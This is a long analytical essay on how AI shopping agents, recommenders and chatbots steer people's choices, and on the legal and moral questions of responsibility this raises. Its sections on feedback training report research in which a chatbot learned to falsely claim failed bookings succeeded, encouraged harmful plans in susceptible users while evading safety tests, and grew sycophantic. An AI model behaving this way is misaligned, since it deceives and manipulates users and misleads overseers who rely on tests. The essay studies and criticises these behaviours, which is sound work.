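In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that the order of products matters a great deal to AI buyers, even though software does not get tired of scrolling as people do. They built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, and told AI models to pick one for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions at random and varying the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges.

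Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. For a product with a 10 percent chance of selection, a "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to between 8 and 9 percent. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, raised it from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

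The study's estimates can be used to calculate how changing a listing's position affects its sales. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 makes 1,000 purchases from eight listings that differ only in position. In the study's statistical model, each position has a weight, and a listing's share of purchases is its position's weight divided by the sum of all eight weights.

1. The bottom right place has a weight of 1.
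2. Being in the top row multiplies the weight by 3.401, and being in the second column by 1.745. The second place in the top row therefore has a weight of 3.401 × 1.745, or about 5.94.
3. The eight weights add up to about 22.02.
4. A listing at the bottom right gets 1/22.02 of the purchases, or about 45 in 1,000. In the second place of the top row, it gets 5.94/22.02, or about 270.

If the shop swaps these two listings, about 225 purchases move from one seller to the other, and the other six sellers notice nothing. The same swap has a different result for each model:

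| Model | Sales at bottom right, per 1,000 | Sales in top row, second column | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 | 270 | +225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 124 | +81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 121 | 81 | −40 |

A seller who paid for that place would lose sales among customers who use Gemini 2.5 Flash. If every customer used the same model, the shop could move more than a fifth of all purchases with one swap.

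Buyers lose nothing from the swap when the listings are equal, but a better position also made the models accept higher prices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset an increase of about 17 percent. An agent can therefore overpay with its user's money because of where a listing appears. The models also made simpler mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of tests.

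Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect on their choices. The effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page, so it does not come from how they read images. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top.

In a market where agents talk to one another, the order in which offers arrive can matter as much as the order on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay. A purchase has value to a customer only if it includes every item and amenity the customer wanted. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But every model tended to accept the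 first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

The agents also made worse choices when they had more options. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor matches filled up the conversation and that the agents then accepted a bad early offer.

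Sellers can also influence agents through what they write. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money, using 113,472 trials with seven models. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95 percent of the choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or 80p to £10.70 on a £50 heater.

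Some of this influence is reasonable. If "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is true, it is information, and a careful human buyer might pay a little more because of it. The models' preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" produced one of the largest premiums, and it is harder to defend because both sentences state the same fact.

More reasoning may not protect shopping agents from nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on six models with preselected options and with nudges that work through reflection. Both changed what the agents chose, and more reasoning appeared to strengthen one effect and weaken the other.

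Developers have since released newer models, and the exact numbers probably won't hold for them. The Gemini update is a reason for caution, because a company that tests its agent and then changes the model no longer knows what the agent tends to choose.

### Whose act is the purchase?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent's authorised acts bind the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty and care. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit, taking no secret payment from the other side and keeping the principal's confidences. Care means working with the competence and diligence normal for that kind of work. But the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument, which can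 be neither principal nor agent. A shopping agent is therefore not a legal agent, and some person must be responsible for what it does.

American contract law settled part of this question before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent." Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew the terms. Under the act's official commentary, whoever uses the program is responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

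So if the parent's agent orders a heater, the parent has normally bought it. The outcome is less clear if the agent spends £120 despite the £80 limit. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions doesn't bind the principal, unless the principal gave the seller reason to think the agent had authority. The 1999 act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but its wording doesn't obviously cover mistakes made by their own program.

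A Canadian case shows how the same approach applies to a seller. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but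 its reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline had provided the chatbot to answer its customers.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

*Moffatt* was about a company's chatbot on its own website. Attribution is harder when a customer directs one company's agent to act in another company's shop. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a trial court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's shop, finding that Perplexity had probably broken the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California statute.

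On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their holding that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reading, the user accesses the computer with the tool's help.

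Amazon and Perplexity had both argued by analogy. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Tung compared the arrangement at the hearing to a user giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. Judge Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not choose between the companies' analogies.

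Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarises Amazon's argument that Perplexity was not passive when it directed the assistant's steps in a customer's account. The argument had some force, because the parent only asks for a heater and Perplexity's system works out what to do next. But the judges had a particular reason to resist it. The statute is also a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour, and the judges feared that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. That reason would not apply to a user's negligence claim over a bad purchase.

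The court limited its ruling to "access" under these statutes, on the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, "including tort claims" (civil claims for harm). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers that the analysis may shift as agents act more autonomously and with less direction from users. Goldman reads the ruling as inviting courts to examine exactly what a provider does for its users. On this reading, a provider that does enough would become the legally relevant actor, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough.

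Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon's suit continues in the trial court.

These rules determine whether the seller can hold the parent to the purchase and whether Amazon can treat Perplexity as an intruder. They do little to settle what Perplexity owes the parent. A human agent's acts bind the principal, who can sue the agent for being disloyal or careless. Software can also bind its user, but it can't owe the user any duties, so unless the law places duties on the company behind it, the user bears the risks of having an agent without the usual protection.

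### Does a conduit defence survive?

A company might argue that its agent only passes on what the parent wants to buy and what the shop has for sale. This argument works when the parent gives a complete instruction, naming the model, the shop and the price, and the agent places exactly that order. The company then resembles a telegraph company sending a customer's message, and the parent could fairly blame it for a garbled order but not for the choice of heater.

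To qualify as a "mere conduit" under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service must not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information in it. If a user asks an agent to "find a safe heater" and the agent picks the heater and the shop, it selects both the content of the order and the receiver, and may also decide when to send it.

Section 230's immunity for publishing other people's information is not much more promising for the provider. Suppose a manufacturer falsely states that its heater has a cut-out switch, and the agent buys the heater for that reason. The manufacturer provided the false statement, but the parent never read it and is complaining about the agent's purchase. A court would have to stretch the word "publisher" to cover that. A better defence on the facts is that a careful buyer would also have believed the manufacturer.

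The Ninth Circuit gave Perplexity protection similar to a conduit's. It accepted Perplexity's argument that the act was someone else's, much as a conduit argues that the message was someone else's. Perplexity's argument gets weaker as the user's instruction gets vaguer. If a parent asks only for "a safe heater" and the agent buys one without a cut-out switch, the parent placed the order for the purposes of contract law but did not decide to buy that heater.

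### A duty of loyalty

Legal scholars proposed loyalty duties for technology companies before AI shopping agents existed. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to users somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that companies should not design their products against the interests of people who trust them. Under such a duty, the company that runs a shopping agent would have to select heaters for the parent's purposes and not for its own profit, refuse undisclosed payments, and hide the parent's budget from the seller.

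The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for a shopping agent than for a social media feed. The user has asked the agent to act, its purchases bind the user, and the user often cannot see the alternatives. The law already requires loyalty from people with that kind of power.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that these duties conflict with loyalty to users if the company makes its money from advertising. This is a serious problem for a free shopping agent that earns money from sellers. It is a smaller problem for an agent that users pay for, which can be loyal to them in the way that a law firm with owners can be loyal to its clients.

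Loyalty can also be hard to define. In the invented example, the parent would have bought the better heater, A, if the assistant had shown it beside a much worse heater instead of beside B. A company that cared only about the result might hide B for the parent's own good, which looks a lot like manipulation. Showing both and explaining the difference in quality would be more respectful, although the parent might still choose B.

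Even perfectly loyal agents can leave buyers as a group worse off. In Guo and colleagues' model, a delegated agent always picks the product that is best for its user at current prices, and sellers set their prices knowing this. Shoppers who undervalue quality differences keep prices down, so an agent that values those differences fully can allow sellers to charge more. Among the AI designs, the shopping platform tends to prefer delegation while hosting the high- and middle-quality products, which can leave consumers worse off overall than the platform's best arrangement without AI. This is a theoretical result about three products, and it is a reason to watch prices rather than to permit disloyal agents.

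Confidentiality is difficult in practice because a shopping agent can reveal how much its user would pay, even when it hasn't been told a budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer shop for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. When the buyer had been given a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, but no budget, the estimate rose by about $1.00 for each extra dollar the customer would really pay. When it had been given only a secret budget, the estimate rose by about 21 cents. Deleting the personal details from the transcript made little difference, because the buyer's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for.

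An agent that represents its user well therefore reveals more about the user, and telling it to keep secrets will not prevent this. Alavi and Nozari suggest changes such as an anonymising intermediary, which would somewhat reduce personalisation. A sensible duty would require only reasonable protection of this kind, since no agent can shop without revealing something.

Some bad choices involve no disloyalty, since nobody at the company gains when, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 favours the second column. The duty of care fits that failure better. It would require a company to test its agent for position effects and correct them, for instance by shuffling the listings several times and comparing the answers.

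### Commissions and the shop's own assistant

Commissions are the most direct test of an agent's loyalty to its user. Suppose sellers pay the agent's provider 5 percent of every sale. The rate is the same for every seller, but the provider earns £4 on an £80 heater and only £2.50 on an equally good £50 one. It earns nothing if the agent advises the parent to keep the old heater. Charging the user a flat fee instead would remove the incentives to recommend the more expensive heater and to recommend buying one at all. Passing the commission on to the user would work nearly as well.

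A shopping agent can steer a user toward a sponsored product through the questions it asks. An inspector who only changed the commission rates and checked whether the agent's purchases changed would miss this. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested AI assistants that ask a question before recommending one of two products. The system that made the recommendation was not given the sponsor's identity. But when Li instructed the questioning system to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product was recommended in 70 percent of 40 cases, up from 40 percent with neutral questions. An assistant recommending heaters could do the same by asking whether quiet running matters more than colour and never mentioning the cut-out switch. When the instructions said only that the platform would benefit from one product and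 that the questioning system should stay helpful, the recommendations did not change. The test was small and used simulated customers, but it shows that an inspector has to examine the agent's questions as well as its ranking.

Under agency law, the parent would not have to prove a loss. An agent who takes a secret commission normally has to hand it over even if the principal got a fair deal. This matters because losses can be hard to find. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. A chatbot that presents itself as an adviser while working for a sponsor has broken the user's trust even if the book was good and the persuasion did little harm.

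Shoppers don't expect a shop assistant to recommend a competitor, and *Moffatt* requires only that a seller's chatbot be accurate. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant should serve the buyer and not act as a merchant's "commission engine", and that a merchant that wants to sell should run a separate agent with an openly commercial role.

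Amazon's Buy for Me completes purchases from outside merchants for customers who ask, so the shop's own assistant also acts as the customer's buyer. Human agents may work for both sides of a deal if both agree after learning the relevant facts, and a label could be one way of getting that agreement. But when Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 percent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the label. Few of them seem to have treated the label as a reason to discount the advice. A stricter rule seems better for an assistant that both sells and buys. It could promote the shop's products while the customer is browsing, but would have to choose in the customer's interest once the customer tells it to choose.

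Customers could also use another company's agent, if shops let them. The Ninth Circuit wrote that banning Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice", but noted in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. If large shops use their terms to block outside agents, many customers will have only the shop's own assistant to buy for them.

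## Systems trained on users' reactions

Trivago chose to favour booking sites that paid more, and Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot which books to promote. Software can also steer people in a direction that nobody chose. If it is trained to maximise some measure of users' reactions, it can score well by changing users so that they react in the way being measured.

### Sport or outrage

Suppose a news app shows a reader one story at a time, about either sport or something outrageous. The reader clicks on a sport story with probability 0.5, however many have come before. The probability of clicking on an outrage story starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 after each one shown, up to 0.8, because each makes the reader a little keener on the next.

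Showing only sport 20 times gives 20 × 0.5 = 10 expected clicks. Showing only outrage 20 times gives 13.25 expected clicks, with 0.30 + 0.35 + … + 0.80 = 6.05 from the first 11 showings and 9 × 0.80 = 7.2 from the other nine.

A system that maximises the next click shows sport, which has a 0.5 chance of being clicked, compared with 0.3 for outrage. One that maximises total clicks shows outrage instead. On average, outrage gets half a click fewer than sport over the first four showings, catches up at the ninth and is ahead from the tenth. By then the reader, who used to prefer sport, prefers outrage.

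A ranking system can learn to promote outrage without anyone at the company planning it. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such systems, the software tries different choices, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts toward the choices that brought more reward. If the reward is total clicks, sequences full of outrage score well and the software produces more of them, even if it has no concept of anger or of readers as people who can change.

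Maximising only the next click gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a fault makes such a system open with five outrage stories. The probability that the user clicks an outrage story is then 0.55, which makes outrage the best choice for the next click, so the system keeps showing it and ends up with 13.25 clicks. If the company runs several systems side by side and keeps whichever gets the most clicks, it will keep the faulty one.

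### When selection favours changing people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this kind of selection. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn it, and "pursued" if the system does it. In the news app, the incentive to show outrage is present all along, but training on the next click alone tends not to reveal it.

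Krueger and colleagues tested whether software rewarded only for immediate results would still learn to pursue later ones. In one test, the software repeatedly chose between two moves, one of which gained half a point now but cost a full point on the next turn. Since it was rewarded only for the current turn, it should always have taken the half point, and under simple training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting systems gave up the half point and scored better on the next turn, although the reward had not changed.

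The same selection method made a simulated news recommender learn faster, and its readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60 percent, which suggests that the problem could grow as systems improve. The simulation cannot show that real readers change this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender put on top. Rotating the systems among separate audiences, so that no system benefited from changes it had caused, worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

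### Would the reader have changed anyway?

People's tastes also change without a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these changes from the ones a recommender causes. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how tastes would shift under a new recommender, so that a company could check its effects before releasing it. Their baseline was the shift that would occur if users saw randomly chosen items.

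In a test on simulated users, a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only at the next step. But when the researchers rescored the same recommendations by users' original tastes, the long-run system scored −0.08 and the next-step system 1.99. They then trained another long-run system to satisfy users' original and baseline tastes as well as their current ones. It scored 6.21 on original tastes and 5.28 for engagement.

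The paper calls this engagement "slightly lower", but it is about 30 percent below what the unrestricted long-run system achieved, and few companies that depend on advertising would consider that a slight drop. The researchers also chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes increases engagement, so the results illustrate the method but are little evidence of how any real feed behaves.

There is less evidence from real users. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found a lasting change in which accounts people followed, but it does not show that X's ranking gained clicks from that change. A platform could test this directly by showing more outrage to one random group of readers and more sport to another for a month, then giving both groups the same shuffled stories for a week. If the first group clicks on outrage more often than the second during that week, the earlier feed has changed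 those readers.

### Which reader should the system serve?

Once a feed has changed a reader's preferences, judging it by the earlier preferences gives a different result from judging it by the later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function, R. The paper replaces R with a family of functions, Rθ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, and lets the system's actions change θ. The designer then has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

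If each click counts as a sign that the reader values the story, the choice gives these results for the news app:

| Whose taste counts | Value of 20 sport stories | Value of 20 outrage stories | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's at each moment | 10 | 13.25 | Outrage |
| The reader's at the start | 10 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | Sport |
| The reader's at the end | 10 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | Outrage |

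A recommender that maximises total clicks judges each item by the reader's taste at that moment. Judging every item by the reader's final taste is even riskier, because outrage then becomes the higher-scoring choice after five showings instead of ten. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this second option, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

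A system that serves users' initial tastes can hold them to views they would otherwise outgrow, even though this looks like the safe choice. It would keep giving conspiracy theories to a reader who arrived hooked on them, and it would score better by reversing any change of mind. It can also push people into lives they will hate. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one.

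The paper compares eight such objectives and finds faults in all of them. One of the most cautious allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. In the news app, this rules out steadily showing the reader outrage stories if "doing nothing" means an all-sport page, but not if it means a blank one, because even the original reader would click on six of the 20 outrage stories. The rule can also forbid many influences that people would later be glad of, such as introducing jazz to someone who currently can't stand it.

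Changing the system's time horizon does not remove the problem either. Clickbait gets the next click but erodes the reader's trust, so a system that counts later clicks will avoid it, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In the news app, however, counting later clicks is what leads the system to promote outrage.

We also can't tell from the probabilities alone which influence is acceptable. If we replace "outrage" with "classical music" in the example, the same probabilities describe a listener acquiring a taste, and most people would approve. It matters whether the person asked for the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her a burger. Her earlier instruction deserves special weight because she gave it for exactly this situation. The news reader never gave an instruction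 either way, but the reader's later preference deserves less weight because the system produced it.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Training a chatbot on users' ratings creates a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small chatbot that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users.

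In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed in a way the user could not see, and users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, a chatbot therapist learned to support users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, because they rated it highly when it did.

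The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users respond in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why so few users can matter. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 conversations are with susceptible users. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70 percent of ordinary users and 20 percent of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10 percent and 90 percent respectively. Giving everyone sound advice gets 6,900 thumbs-ups, encouraging everyone gets 1,160, and encouraging only the susceptible users while giving the rest sound advice gets 7,040. In that last case, an inspector who read 50 of the conversations at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

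Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the test scores, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. When they used a second model to filter out bad conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to discourage bookings instead, which is harder to detect.

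The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. It therefore shows what training can produce if such people exist, but not how many there are. At least a few people in a large user base will very likely reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A real case occurred the following year, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

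According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This early assessment does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update combined several changes.

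OpenAI's tests failed to stop the flattering model. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model is bad at detecting flattery, because flattery makes people like the model. OpenAI had used much the same signal, users' approval, to train the update and to check it.

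In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But if they come to depend on flattery, training for long-term satisfaction may reward it even more, as ranking by total clicks rewards outrage.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. But ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could have people investigate low-rated answers without rewarding the model for high ratings.

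### Training a chatbot to persuade

OpenAI did not set out to make people angrier or more impulsive, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) changed people's minds on purpose in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in the experiments, in which 19 language models argued for a position on a political issue. The researchers measured participants' agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of a control group.

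To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With a small open model, this raised the average shift from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the shift achieved by a far larger version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

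The reward model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The more persuasive replies contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The false claims probably did not make the replies more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up did not have that effect. More likely, accuracy fell because the reward did not penalize errors.

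Developers' own training can have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The later version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The comparison does not show which part of OpenAI's training caused these differences.

About two fifths of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. But the researchers paid participants, whose conversations averaged nine minutes, and few people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

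### What developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". A summary by OpenAI also lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the document's aims.

These rules fit a propagandist who uses a chatbot to deceive voters, or an assistant instructed to push a product. They fit the news app less well, because nobody is using it to manipulate readers and it is only optimising its score. The *Model Spec* recognises that a model might pursue the wrong objective. But the remedies it gives for this, such as asking clarifying questions, cover the model's behaviour in a conversation, not what the developer rewards during training.

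In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, and the preface says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI also trains its models to follow its rules, but when it sets rewards, it considers correctness, safety and whether users like the answer as well as agreement with the *Model Spec*.

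The GPT-4o update shows that training can override a written rule. The *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy, but the model became sycophantic once the balance of rewards changed. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document. No one can tell from a company's rules alone how much weight training gives them relative to users' approval.

OpenAI's promises after the withdrawal may matter more than the wording of the rule. The company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over problems such as deception, even if user trials looked good.

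Anthropic and OpenAI both have an incentive to keep people talking, whatever their advertising policies, because both sell subscriptions, which depend on users coming back. Advertising adds another incentive, since a longer conversation has room for more advertisements. Anthropic has removed this second incentive by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude, while OpenAI has promised only that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers.

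### Is the steering the system's own act?

Nobody in the news app example intends to make readers angrier, so it is unclear whether the app manipulates them or their anger is only a side effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four criteria for manipulation by AI: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system with an incentive to manipulate users may never discover the behaviour that would raise its score. A chatbot can also produce manipulative lines without such an incentive, because it picked them up from novels in its training data. The paper therefore adds a criterion of intent, which separates systematic patterns from accidents. A system has intent if it makes sense to see it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious.

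One test the paper discusses is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the company retrains the news app on readers whose interest in outrage stays at 0.3. Twenty outrage stories then yield only six clicks, so the system that maximises total clicks switches to sport. It had shown outrage stories because of how they changed readers, and in that sense steering those readers was its own act.

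The faulty next-click system, by contrast, shows outrage because the reader already clicks on it, not because of how it changes the reader. But the company's selection of that system does pass the test, because with readers whose interest never grew, the system would have got 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.5 = 9 clicks against 10 for its rivals, and the company would have dropped it. The steering here comes from the selection process, which includes the people who run it.

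*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the same ideas to the act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It treats intent as a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome, without requiring the system to plan as a human does. A system that reliably shows readers outrage because outrage changes them could meet the "purposefully" requirement, even if everyone at the company would prefer it to show something else.

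It is easy to show that the news app's influence is covert. Readers may know that software picks their stories without knowing that their tastes are changing, and they would not learn this from a notice saying "we show you what you like". It is harder to show that the influence is harmful, because readers would judge it differently before and after their tastes changed. Influence can also be welcome, as when a student asks a maths program to improve their understanding.

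Steering counts as the system's act when the system reliably acts on an incentive to steer, even without human-like intention, but the incentive alone is not enough. This does not shift the blame from people to software, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe. They also mention the view that a person needs only an aim, and recklessness about how to achieve it, to count as manipulating others. A company would fit that description if it rewarded its system for total clicks, saw in its own tests that readers were getting angrier, and left the reward unchanged.

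## Does the legal line match moral responsibility?

A news company that keeps rewarding clicks after seeing its readers get angrier seems blameworthy, but it is hard to say which law it has broken. The Munich court, by contrast, held Google responsible for a false statement that nobody at the company had written or read. Comparing the eight cases helps explain these mismatches.

### Six factors in eight cases

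Much of what the table reports about TikTok and the Buffalo feeds is still only alleged.

| Case | Chose the order? | Knew the content? | Served its own interest? | Aimed to change the choice? | Could the person notice and resist? | Whose decision came between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The travel agent could, the traveller hardly | The travel agent's and the traveller's |
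| Trivago's green offer | Yes | Prices and fees | Yes | Yes | Partly, since other offers were a click away | The user's |
| TikTok's For You page | Yes, by software | Allegedly | Yes | Toward watching, not imitating | Hardly, at ten | The child's |
| The Buffalo feeds | Yes, by software | In general, but not the plan | Yes | Toward longer use | The victims could not | The gunman's |
| Coyote's map | It set the rule | No | Disputed | Only by informing drivers | Not once a report had gone | Other drivers', then the user's |
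| Google's AI Overviews | Yes, by software | Not before a complaint | Indirectly | No sign of it | By opening links, which few do | The reader's |
| Shopping agents | Yes, by software | The software reads the listings | If sellers pay it | If told to sell | Only by refusing or returning the product | Often nobody's |
| Systems trained on reactions | Training did | Usually not | Yes | No person need have | Hardly | The user's |

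Every service chose the order of its information or set the rule for ordering it, so that factor alone cannot distinguish Trivago from Coyote. The courts distinguish them by other factors, and each legal test uses only a few.

| Legal test | What it depends on | What it mostly ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Common carriage in Ohio | Whether the business transports things for all comers | Whose interest the order serves |
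| Section 230 | Who provided the information | What the service knew, on most courts' reading |
| EU hosting exemption | Knowledge, or control in the operator's interest | How strongly the order affects people |
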